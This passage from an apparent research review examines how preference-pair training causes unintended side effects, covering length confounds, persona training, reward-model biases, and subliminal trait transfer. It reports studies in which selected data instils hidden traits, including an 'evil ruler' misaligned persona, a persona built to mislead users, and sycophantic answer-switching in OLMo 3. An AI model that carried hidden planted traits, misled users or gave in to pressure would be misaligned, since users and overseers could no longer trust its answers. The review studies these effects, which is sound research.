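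| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | AI feedback | 118 | about 35 | 5.88 | 85.4% |
| 7B | Context distillation | 118 | 34 | 5.73 | 89.5% |
| 30B | AI feedback | 108 | 85 | 4.51 | 47.8% |
| 30B | Context distillation | 108 | 38 | 5.72 | 74.9% |

RLCD won clearly in the three comparisons where its answers were about three times as long as the rival's, and tied in the one where the lengths were similar. Four comparisons are too few to prove that length was the reason, and longer answers are often more useful. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the context-distilled model replied "The light bulb", while the RLCD model wrote a paragraph that mentioned the phonograph and other inventions, which most people would find more helpful. RLCD also beat the untrained model by a wider margin, 6.52 to 2.48, even though that model's answers averaged 79 tokens, so something besides length must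 have improved.

More words also leave more room for mistakes. In one sample conversation about how to get to the Gershwin Theatre in New York, the two RLCD models placed the theatre around 47th Street and on 45th Street. The AI-feedback model trained on the 30B judge's labels gave the correct address, on 51st Street. A single example is weak evidence about accuracy in general, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. Raters who compare two answers quickly may not look up an address.

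Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate each answer's "harmlessness, helpfulness, and level of detail", even on the safety questions. A model that learned to write longer answers could therefore win more often without becoming any safer.

Maiya and colleagues didn't report length either, but their sample answers show a large change in form. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered many questions with a numbered list of items with bold titles, including questions about its favourite topics, its ideal dinner guests and its knowledge of differential geometry. The sarcastic, remorseful and impulsive versions all answered in short, chatty paragraphs. None of these personas is defined by a dislike of lists, so the change probably came from the teacher's conversational writing.

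The change in form can remove content. One user asked whether it was normal to call the police about a neighbour's barking dog. The original model suggested six things to consider, including the local noise rules, animal control and a written record of the barking. The final nonchalant model suggested a chat through the fence and told the user not to stress about it. Simple advice is part of that persona, so some of the loss was intentional. But the example doesn't fit well with Maiya and colleagues' description of their method as changing the manner of an answer more than its content.

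Other developers do control length when they build preference data. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses a judge to label preference pairs and excludes any pair in which one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The same filter would work on pairs made by changing the prompt, but for an instruction like "be concise" it would discard the pairs in which the instruction had worked best.

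### Can users still ask for something else?

A model trained on prompt-made pairs is supposed to acquire a new default but still be able to provide the old behaviour when a user asks for it. Butcher's name experiment suggests that the old behaviour may not fully recover.

Butcher told the trained summariser to include all personal information and give everyone's full name. The average number of names rose from 0.20 to 1.78, which the paper presents as evidence that the model could still include names. But this was only about 40% of the 4.37 names that the base model gave without the instruction. The training prompts never mentioned names, so the effect of training had spread to a request that the data didn't cover.

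Butcher's experiments on ignoring instructions show the same tendency to generalise. After training, the model ignored "Speak in the style of a pirate", as intended, and also a request to write "in the manner of a pirate captain". This is useful for blocking a kind of request however users phrase it. Butcher didn't test whether the model would still follow requests for other styles, such as that of a cowboy or a Victorian novelist.

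Maiya and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps its persona despite instructions. They added one of eight instructions to each query, meant to make the model drop its persona, and again used the classifier to try to identify the persona. Trained models stayed in character more reliably than models given the persona in a system prompt. Some of the eight instructions challenge the model to reveal its "real identity", and a model with a settled character might reasonably carry on as before. Others are ordinary requests, such as "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style." A user who sends that to a sarcastic assistant and gets more sarcasm would say the assistant had failed to follow a simple instruction.

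The test therefore can't distinguish a deeply learned persona from a weaker ability to follow instructions about style. The "Tell me more" test is better evidence, because nobody asks the model to change its style.

Two other designs keep the instruction in the training data to preserve control. Gallego (2024), in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, adds a system prompt that switches safety behaviour on or off, and reports that models followed it and kept their original abilities. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) uses the same two answers twice, with the first marked as chosen under one system prompt and as rejected under the other.

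With this second design, no feature of the answers can earn a higher reward under both prompts. If the first answer is longer, its length is rewarded under one prompt and penalised under the other. The model can still learn to write longer answers whenever the first system prompt appears, so the side effect becomes tied to that prompt instead of disappearing. The design also doesn't give the model the new default that Butcher and Maiya and colleagues wanted.

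### When another model writes the chosen answers

Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. In each pair, one response came from GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model prompted with a constitution, and the other came from the model being trained, without the constitution. The responses therefore differed both in whether the constitution was used and in which model wrote them. DPO ran at β = 0.1, which in theory strongly amplifies both differences, although the researchers added two terms to the loss that make training more stable.

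To separate the two, a developer would need a third set of answers, written by GLM without a constitution. Training with those as the chosen answers would show how much of the change comes from the teacher alone. Maiya and colleagues didn't run this comparison, but some of their results suggest that the teacher or the training procedure had effects of its own.

Maiya and colleagues measured the models' preferences by naming two traits in a prompt, telling the model to adopt one without saying which, and having a judge identify its choice. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training with the loving constitution. They conclude that character training makes different models converge on the same persona. But all three models had learned from the same teacher,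 GLM, so they could have converged partly on GLM's manner. GLM was also the judge, which makes this harder to rule out. The paper acknowledges that using models to evaluate other models may be circular.

The tests of general ability give a stronger hint. Maiya and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks on three of the eleven personas. The "flourishing" persona puts the good of humanity first, and the misaligned persona tries to mislead the user. These are some of the results for Qwen, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.4 points on the first two benchmarks and 3.1 on the last.

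| Benchmark | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (resisting popular false beliefs) | 54.7% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 35.6% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 59.5% | 70.2% | 70.0% | 67.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.1% | 74.2% | 74.4% | 73.5% |

In Maiya and colleagues' table, Qwen scored about 7 points lower on TruthfulQA with either of the well-meaning personas, a drop roughly four times the standard error of the difference. This doesn't support their statement that the only notable losses came from the misaligned persona, whose constitution encourages subtly wrong answers. The drop is especially awkward for the flourishing persona, since its description calls for telling hard truths.

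Both well-meaning personas raised Qwen's WinoGrande score by between 10 and 11 points, and the misaligned one raised it by nearly 8, though WinoGrande has nothing to do with love or human flourishing. Since different constitutions shifted an unrelated score by similar amounts, the cause is probably something they share, possibly the teacher, the format of the training data or the later stage in which the model wrote about itself. On Llama, the well-meaning personas changed the WinoGrande score by only about 1 point, so the effect also depends on the model being trained.

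The second training stage also makes the coherence results harder to interpret. A GLM judge rated the fully trained models more coherent than prompted ones in 89.2% of comparisons for Llama, 93.4% for Qwen and 56.5% for Gemma. It also chose the fully trained models over versions trained only on the preference stage in 75% to 88% of comparisons. These results are good evidence for the complete procedure, but they don't show that the preference pairs improved coherence, because the paper doesn't compare the preference-stage models with prompted ones on coherence.

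### How much did the studies check?

The case for the method is that it removed names, reduced unsupported claims, produced answers that people preferred, and gave models personas that lasted beyond the first reply. A developer who wants one of these results may not mind if the answers also become a little shorter or friendlier.

This defence is strongest for RLCD's helpfulness results. Raters saw complete answers and said which was more helpful, so a side effect that made an answer noticeably worse would have counted against it. The other target measures are narrower, and several improve when the model says less. For example, a very short summary names nobody and makes few unsupported claims, and an irrelevant reply is harmless. A model could therefore score well on those measures even if it had become less useful.

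| Study | Main measures | Checks for other changes | Not reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butcher | Names, BBQ, factual consistency | HellaSwag | Length, refusals, tone |
| Yang and colleagues | Ratings by people and GPT-4 | Length, repetition, fluency, helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Accuracy, refusals of harmless requests |
| Maiya and colleagues | Persona classifier, choice of traits | Coherence, five benchmarks for three personas | Length, format, refusals |

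HellaSwag and the benchmarks that Maiya and colleagues used are poor tests for most side effects. The standard versions of these tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to a few ready-made answers. The model writes nothing, so the tests can't show whether it has become long-winded, apologetic or quick to refuse. A good score means the model hasn't lost much knowledge or reasoning ability.

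Liu and colleagues' main check on text quality was perplexity, which is low when another language model can predict the text well. They reported that training hardly changed it. But eleven of their twelve figures for the untrained model and the rival methods are identical to those in the RLCD paper, and the twelfth differs by 0.01. The RLCD paper used an older model, and one of its three sets of prompts asked for story outlines, which Liu and colleagues didn't test. The figures can't all be right for both studies, so they shouldn't count as evidence that the text was as good as before.

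Dhoot and colleagues trained four Qwen and Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to be moderately risk-averse. They used context distillation, with a copy of the same model as the teacher and a constitution in its prompt. This avoids confusing the effect of the prompt with the effect of using a different model as the teacher. They also trained models on three control constitutions to see which changes came from distillation itself.

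The models' general knowledge barely changed. Average scores on a corrected version of MMLU stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the base model, as did the controls' scores. But Dhoot and colleagues found that all four models had become more inclined to prefer a reward now over a better one later, an attitude the constitution was not meant to change. Preferences for safe gains and early gains may go together in ordinary text, in which case survey researchers would expect this side effect. The two Qwen models also became less decisive in their preferences, but so did the controls, so the risk-averse constitution wasn't responsible for that change.

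## Which accidental differences between paired responses do models learn?

Preference training rewards a model for any feature that distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones. In theory, the model learns each difference, intended or not, to the extent that it predicts which response was chosen. In practice, models learn some differences much more readily than others. They pick up obvious habits, such as jargon, and can also pick up patterns too faint for a reader to notice.

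### How a slight lean in the data becomes a strong preference

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five visible features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 queries to show more of that feature. It then rewrote each exaggerated version back into a plain one, so that both answers in a pair showed the effects of rewriting. In an example about exercise, the plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis".

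Three people compared the two answers in each pair, and the majority decided which was better. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three commercial chat models judged them. The models preferred the exaggerated answer more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than random guessing.

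Across the five features, people slightly preferred responses with less of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model tended to score responses with more of it higher (+0.36).

How much models differ from people varies a lot by feature, though. Models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred them about as often, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. With sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. The chat models chose it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

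All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a large collection of preference pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues checked it for the same biases. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used lists, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 54 to 46 split in favor of jargon adds log(54.4/45.6), or about 0.18, to the score of an answer with jargon. Other differences outweigh a bonus that small in most pairs, but if two answers differ only in jargon, the one with jargon always gets the higher score.

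Further training on this reward can then make a model use jargon more often. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain jargon, and jargon is unrelated to everything else the reward depends on. Reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of jargon by (54.4/45.6)¹⁰, or about 5.8, which raises the share to 59%. This figure is calculated rather than measured. The imbalance in the data also doesn't prove that the reward models learned to favour jargon from it, since the language models they were built on may have favoured technical wording already.

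Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how lopsided the pairs were, but they didn't vary the share of lopsided pairs to test how large it has to be. There is reason to expect a small share to be enough, because pairs in which both answers have a feature, or neither does, provide no evidence about it. If an instruction raises refusals of harmless queries from 1% to 4%, only about 5% of the pairs contain exactly one refusal, but the refusal is the chosen response in 80% of those. The other 95% provide no evidence against refusing to offset this.

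### Correcting the lean

To remove these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and left the chosen answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary ones.

This halved the average gap between how often the reward models and people preferred the exaggerated answer, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

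Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With 100 pairs per feature, the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, which is likely because the feature always appears on the rejected side of the new pairs. A model trained on them learns that lists, for example, are bad rather than irrelevant. This works for a feature that people dislike, but it replaces one confound with its opposite if people like the feature or don't care about it. A developer who wanted the reward model to ignore a feature would need it on the chosen side in as many pairs as on the rejected side.

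The experiment does provide better causal evidence than the correlations. Changing which side a feature appeared on changed what the reward models preferred.

### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

A visible cue can also stop a model from learning what the pairs were meant to teach. Wang, Chen and colleagues found signs of this in safety training in *More is Less* (2025). They used DPO to train six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying the source of the responses. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harm, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table averages the results over the six models.

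| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decided the label | Successful attacks, average | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-preferred, from the dataset | The model's own | Source | 57% | 31–69% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | Source | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | Source | 55% | 33–69% |
| Best of six similar models' | Worst of the same pool | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
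| Best of eleven models' | Worst of the same pool | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| From the original dataset | From the original dataset | People | 26% | 4–41% |
| The model's own | The model's own | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

The three worst sources label each response by where it came from, as prompt-made pairs do. Wrong labels probably explain some of their disadvantage, since nobody checked that the chosen response was safer. Comparing the model's own responses with the two pools is fairer, because a reward model picked the best and worst responses in all three. In that comparison, drawing on six similar models instead of one still doubled the attack rate, from 14% to 28%.

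When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier could also separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones with almost no overlap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were learning superficial patterns instead of what makes a reply safe. DPO's weighting would explain this, because a pair has little influence on later updates once the model can order it correctly by the writer's style. Further training would then teach the model almost nothing about harm.

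The harm didn't show up in tests of general ability. Wang and colleagues varied the source of responses to everyday prompts in the same way, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 56% and 58% on five benchmarks with every source.

Counting refusals would have missed it too. Wang and colleagues also report a keyword measure, which treats an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. By that measure, attacks succeeded 64% of the time against the version of Llama 2 7B trained on GPT-4o's responses and 66% of the time against the version trained on its own. By GPT-4o's ratings, the figures were 53% and 10%. The version trained on its own responses had mostly learned to avoid harm without using the stock phrases. A developer who balanced "I cannot" across the two sides of each pair would therefore have controlled for wording that had little to do with the result.

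Attack rates were lowest for models trained on pairs that were moderately easy to classify. Wang and colleagues say that very similar responses may carry too weak a safety signal. The worse results for the most easily classified pairs matter for prompt-made pairs, because opposed prompts are attractive for the clear contrast they produce. Maiya and colleagues pair responses from a larger model with responses from the model being trained, which is the same structure as the worst sources in the table. Using a single model for both responses avoids the difference between writers, but an instruction can leave an equally obvious mark, as it did with the apologetic openings in RLCD.

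Wang and colleagues tried to identify the cue in the version with human-preferred responses, where the attack rate was 51%. The rate was 49% when they made the average lengths similar, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. With 100 test requests, none of these results is clearly different from 51%. The models had learned a reliable difference between the two sides other than length, formatting or relevance.

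### Differences too faint to see

A model can tell paired responses apart almost perfectly using differences that are useless to a reader. Suppose an answer contains 300 places where either of two words would do equally well, and a styled prompt raises the chance of one of them from 50% to 57% at each place. The styled answer will contain about 171 of the favoured words and the bare answer about 150. Readers wouldn't notice the difference, but a model that knew which words to count could pick out the styled answer in about 96% of pairs.

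Research on subliminal learning shows that models learn from patterns like these. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* recounts the best-known example, in which researchers told GPT-4.1 to write sequences of numbers and fill them with a love of owls. Another copy of GPT-4.1 trained on those numbers also expressed a love of owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes a student model trained only on numbers from a cat-loving teacher. Asked for its favourite animal, the student replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

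*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) points out that subliminal learning is a form of context distillation when a prompt gives the teacher its trait. The queries, however, are unrelated to the instruction. Context distillation works because a prompted answer contains the effects of its prompt. Subliminal learning shows that these effects are present even when the answer cannot express what the prompt asked for.

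### Finding a hidden prompt in ordinary pairs

Nobody has to write new data to produce such an effect. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that it's enough to choose the right subset of an ordinary preference dataset. Their method is called Logit-Linear Selection. It starts with a system prompt s that describes some behaviour, such as loving owls, and gives each existing pair a score:

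w = [log P(y_w | x, s) − log P(y_w | x)] − [log P(y_l | x, s) − log P(y_l | x)].

Here P is the probability under a selector model, x is the query, and y_w and y_l are the chosen and rejected responses. The first bracket is how much the system prompt raises the log-probability of the chosen response, and the second is the same for the rejected one. For example, suppose the prompt changes the log-probability of the chosen response from −200 to −198 and that of the rejected response from −180 to −181. The score is 2 − (−1) = 3. The rejected response is still far more likely under the model, but the score depends only on these changes.

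The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student on them with DPO, without the system prompt. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), a lecture by one of the researchers, describes the main experiments. The pairs came from Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training helpful assistants. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored them. The researchers kept the top tenth, then removed examples directly related to the target behaviour.

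- To instil a love of an animal, they removed every example that mentioned it. They then counted how often the student brought the animal up in answers to ten general-knowledge prompts. One trained student, asked to explain budgeting, warned about an elephant in the bushes.
- To make the student answer in another language, they kept only examples in English.
- To produce misalignment, they used a system prompt describing an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. Asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as a king, a trained student said it would punish dissent harshly.

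The language result is the hardest to explain by visible content, because a model cannot learn to answer in Spanish by copying English. The student must already have known Spanish, and training on the pairs changed when it used Spanish. In lecture notes on the same work, Syla and Li (2026) describe these effects as amplifying the model's latent tendencies rather than giving it new information.

The explanation relies on an approximation. Aden-Ali and colleagues represent each system prompt as a vector φ(s) and each query with its response as a vector ψ(x, y), so that

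log P(y | x, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(x, y)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Vectors with around 10,000 entries work well, which is very few compared with the number of possible texts. The behaviour then corresponds to a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ is the empty system prompt. The score of a pair measures how far the difference between its two responses points in that direction.

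Most pairs point only slightly towards or away from v, but small pushes in the same direction add up. Suppose each selected pair pushes the model towards the trait by 0.02 on average, with random variation of about 1 from pair to pair. Over 100 pairs, the average pushes add up to 2 and the random variation to about 10, which is enough to hide the trait. Over 25,000 pairs, the average pushes add up to 500, well above the random variation of about 158.

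Aden-Ali and colleagues also prove that, if the approximation holds and some milder assumptions are met, training a student on the selected pairs changes its preferences between responses in a way that correlates with how the system prompt would have changed them. This result doesn't guarantee that the student will behave exactly as if it had the prompt.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the effect persists across models with different architectures, and Hu and colleagues confirmed this with other behaviours. They had a small model, OLMo 2 1B, score 740,000 Tulu pairs and kept 25,000 for sycophancy and 25,000 for misalignment. They then trained five students on each set, four of them unrelated to OLMo 2 1B or from a different generation. The selected pairs increased the target trait more than a random sample of the same size. Each student trained only on its 25,000 pairs, so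 the result doesn't show that those pairs would have the same effect when mixed into the full dataset, where they make up 3%.

The score is also the quantity that DPO learns from prompt-made pairs. With p and q again standing for the distributions of responses to the styled and bare prompts, w is the gap in log(p/q) between the two responses. When the chosen response comes from p and the rejected one from q, the average score is

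D_KL(p ‖ q) + D_KL(q ‖ p),

which is positive whenever the instruction changes anything. Aden-Ali and colleagues had to search ordinary data for pairs that point towards a prompt. A developer who makes pairs by changing the prompt gets them automatically, including on queries where the instruction seems irrelevant.

### A preference hidden in the labels

Labels from a judge can carry hidden traits too. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested the case where the judge affects only the label. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy, the judge, scored each continuation twice, once with a neutral system prompt and once with one saying it loved a particular animal. The continuation whose log-probability rose most under the animal prompt became the chosen response, and the one whose log-probability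 rose least became the rejected response.

The student then trained on 30,000 of these pairs with DPO. It had generated all the text itself, so it could learn about the animal only from which sequence the judge had picked. Magistrali and colleagues also trained another student on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and a control student on pairs selected without the animal prompt. They asked each student 50 multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. The table shows how often each student gave the target animal a higher probability than the control did, so 50% means no difference.

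| Target animal | Judge's labels | Swapped labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

Swapping the labels reversed the effect for cats and lions, which is strong evidence that the labels caused it. The method failed for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that how much the judge initially liked the animal may affect how clean the signal is, but they do not establish the mechanism.

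They also ran a second round using new sequences written by the trained students. With DPO, the total difference between normal and swapped training shrank for all three animals, from 13.3 to 8.2 points for cats. When they trained students to imitate the chosen sequences instead, the difference grew, from 1.2 to 1.9 points for cats, although imitation had a much weaker effect to begin with and used only 10,000 examples.

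The setting is artificial, because the judge picked the two extremes out of five and the researchers read its internal probabilities. But the result means that replacing prompt-based labels with a judge doesn't automatically remove hidden differences, because the judge's own prompt and character can also introduce them.

### Sycophancy in a real training pipeline

The experiments with owls and cats were designed to produce hidden transfer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be an accidental case in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published its preference data and the model at each stage of training.

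The sycophancy test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. It followed each answer with one of eleven challenges, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

About half of the preference data consisted of pairs labelled by which model wrote each response. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

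The large Qwen model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students using different pairs of teachers and found that the log of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. They derive this relationship by taking log(p/q), the reward implied by pairs made with two different prompts, and replacing the two prompts with the two teachers.

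The pairs contain almost nothing that looks like giving in to the user. Only 4% of the conversations have more than one turn, and only 11 conversations include a user correcting a fact. In those 11, the user usually asks the model to update something it missed. A judge model found that 5.93% of chosen responses and 6.41% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When exactly one response accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Judging by their visible content, these pairs should have made the model less sycophantic.

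Another possible explanation doesn't require a hidden signal. The larger teacher is also more capable, so the two teachers differ in quality as well as sycophancy. A student might learn from visible differences to take users' requests more seriously, and then treat "Correct yourself" as one more request. Blank and colleagues checked for agreement with users' beliefs, but not for this kind of obedience. Results from a second model, Tülu 3 8B, provide some evidence that learning from better answers isn't enough to increase sycophancy. Training on its DPO data, which contained pairs that GPT-4 models had judged for quality, slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the responses with the two Qwen teachers, sycophancy more than doubled, but the quality gap may also have been larger in the rewritten pairs.

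Either way, the model learned a behaviour its developers hadn't asked for, and a reader would have found no sign of it in the pairs. Removing the 60,000 pairs most closely linked to the behaviour didn't reduce it. The students needed about 75,000 pairs to reach the full effect, which suggests the signal is weak in each pair but present in almost all of them.

### Why matching the pairs isn't enough

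A developer who finds that styled responses are longer can discard pairs with unequal lengths, and can do the same for tone, lists and refusals. This removes only the differences that the developer measures, so the remaining pairs may still differ in ways other than the intended attribute.

To see what can remain, suppose the developer uses the instruction "be formal" and worries that the model will become cold. Call the second trait's prompt t, and let p_s and p_t be the distributions of responses under the two prompts. We can score the formal pairs for coldness using the selection formula. If the instructions change the responses only a little, the average score is approximately

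Cov( log[p_s(y)/q(y)], log[p_t(y)/q(y)] ),

where the covariance is over the model's bare answers. It is positive if the wordings that become more likely under "be formal" also tend to become more likely under a request to be cold. The answers don't have to be cold, and the queries can be about spreadsheets. Matching the pairs on length removes whatever part of this overlap comes from length, but leaves the part that comes from thousands of small word choices.

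If the linear picture is right, training on enough of these pairs would make the model colder, but the experiments on hidden transfer did not test this prediction. They used prompts about animals, languages, flattery and evil rulers, or teachers of very different sizes. None took an everyday instruction such as "be concise", matched the pairs on every visible feature, and tested the trained model for unrelated traits. That experiment would be the most direct test of whether careful matching isolates an attribute.

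The evidence shows that reading a sample of the pairs and finding nothing wrong, a common way to defend a dataset, is not an adequate defense. In Magistrali and colleagues' experiment, a reader would have seen only numbers. In the OLMo 3 data, the visible rate of agreement was slightly higher in the rejected responses, yet sycophancy still rose.

Visible differences still matter even when there are hidden ones. A visible feature on one side of most pairs gives the model a much stronger signal than a faint pattern does, and developers know how to measure and balance it.

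### When hidden transfer weakens or fails

Hidden transfer is less likely when both sides of a pair have the same hidden traits. In the OLMo 3 analysis, the logarithm used to predict a student's sycophancy is zero when both teachers give in equally often, so Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy. Using one model with two prompts is similar to choosing matched teachers, but the prompts can still give the model different traits.

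Mixing sources also helps. The other half of the OLMo 3 data came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better and worse responses. Training on that half alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. With a pool, the same hidden trait is less likely to appear consistently in the better responses or consistently in the worse ones. Wang and colleagues instead found a benefit from using a single source in safety training, but that source was the model being trained, which also removes differences between writers.

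How much sycophancy rises depends on the training method. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only to imitate the chosen responses, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as with DPO. Six other methods that use both responses in each pair raised it at least as much as DPO, so replacing DPO with another contrastive loss is unlikely to solve the problem.

Transfer is also weaker when the judge has to express its preference in words. Magistrali and colleagues first read the judge's probabilities directly, then replaced it with one that saw two number sequences and named the one that better matched its "inner preferences". The student trained on the new judge's labels liked the target animal more than the student trained on swapped labels in 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Successful transfer would give figures well above 50%. The researchers take these results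 as a sign of robustness, but 0% isn't the same as no effect, because it means the student trained on swapped labels liked cats more on every question. Either the labels carried a signal in the wrong direction or the two training runs differed for some other reason.

A shared starting point between student and teacher matters most when the data is narrow. With number sequences, traits transfer most consistently when both come from the same model. Ordinary text on a wide range of subjects can transfer traits between different models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing on positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between model families through normal-looking text. Logit-Linear Selection is supposed to work across models for a related reason. Syla and Li explain that the theory assumes different models represent queries and responses in roughly the same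 way, and that it predicts transfer only where this holds.

The selection method can fail even on ordinary pairs. Blank and colleagues used it to pick the 25,000 most sycophantic pairs from the half of the OLMo 3 data written by the two Qwen models. Training on them raised sycophancy by less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs, and there was no difference with the settings used for OLMo 3 itself. The method worked as expected on Tulu 2.5. They attribute the failure on OLMo 3 to the signal being spread through the whole dataset, so that no subset stands out.

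Some student models don't learn a trait that is present in their training data. Hu and colleagues found that two Llama 3 models barely changed when trained on numbers from teacher models that favored a particular animal, although a search for the prompt that best explained the numbers could still identify the animal. The students did learn the trait when the researchers either added 16 random tokens to the system prompt during training and testing or trained only the table that converts tokens into vectors. If one student learns no unwanted trait from a set of pairs, that is therefore only weak evidence that the pairs contain none, because another model, or the same model with different training settings, may still learn one.

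## Does a prompted response show what people want?

Even if an instruction changed only the quality it named, people might not want the chosen response. The model's output may not match what they mean by the quality. They may want less of it than the instruction produces, or want it only for some queries. The person who wrote the prompt may also have different values from the people who will use the model.

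### What the model takes a word to mean

A styled response shows what the model does when its prompt contains a word like "unbiased" or "enthusiastic". Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) call this the model's operational semantics. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, they searched for words whose effects would surprise people. For each word, they computed how the model's internal representation of a plain prompt would have to change to make the styled output more likely. Words that require similar changes should have similar effects. They then looked for pairs of words that required similar changes but that all three human annotators expected to be unrelated or opposed, and tested the effects on real prompts with GPT-4 as the judge.

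When Llama 3 8B wrote an "enthusiastic" article, GPT-4 judged it more dishonest than the plain version 97% of the time. In one such article, the model wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had found water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, a possible sign of life. When Mistral 7B edited its answers to support the "value of freedom", a phrase from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, the answers became more manipulative 85% of the time.

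These are among the worst cases, and they come from small, old models. The judge only compared two texts, so "more dishonest" may mean only slightly more dishonest. For Llama 3's articles, the predicted effect appeared 80% of the time in pairs that the method flagged, but also 48% of the time in pairs picked only because people thought the effect unlikely.

It's hard to tell whether the hype in the telescope article is a side effect of enthusiasm or reflects how the model interprets enthusiasm. This matters because a developer can try to remove a side effect from the pairs, but training on the pairs teaches that interpretation.

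The word "unbiased" is a clearer case. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions whose correct answers require telling social groups apart, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Adding any of four published prompts that ask for unbiased answers lowered the scores of three large models in nearly every test. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in a job would then answer that neither sex was. The models responded to "unbiased" as an instruction to treat all groups identically.

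Many researchers have also used "unbiased" to mean ignoring group differences. Wang and Phan's team reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 favour a model that does this. BBQ, the test on which Butcher's "unbiased" training run backfired, also favours such a model. A developer who trains on "unbiased" answers and then checks them with such a test may therefore use the same narrow meaning in both steps and find no problem.

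Instructions that describe a person can produce a caricature, which *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines as a response that identifies the persona and exaggerates its typical features at the expense of the topic. They measured identifiability by training a classifier to tell the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person", and exaggeration by placing each answer on a scale between language typical of the persona and language typical of the topic. When GPT-4 discussed computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mainly about identity, whereas it wrote about computers when it answered as a "person". Responses were especially prone to caricature when the persona belonged to a political or marginalised group, or when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

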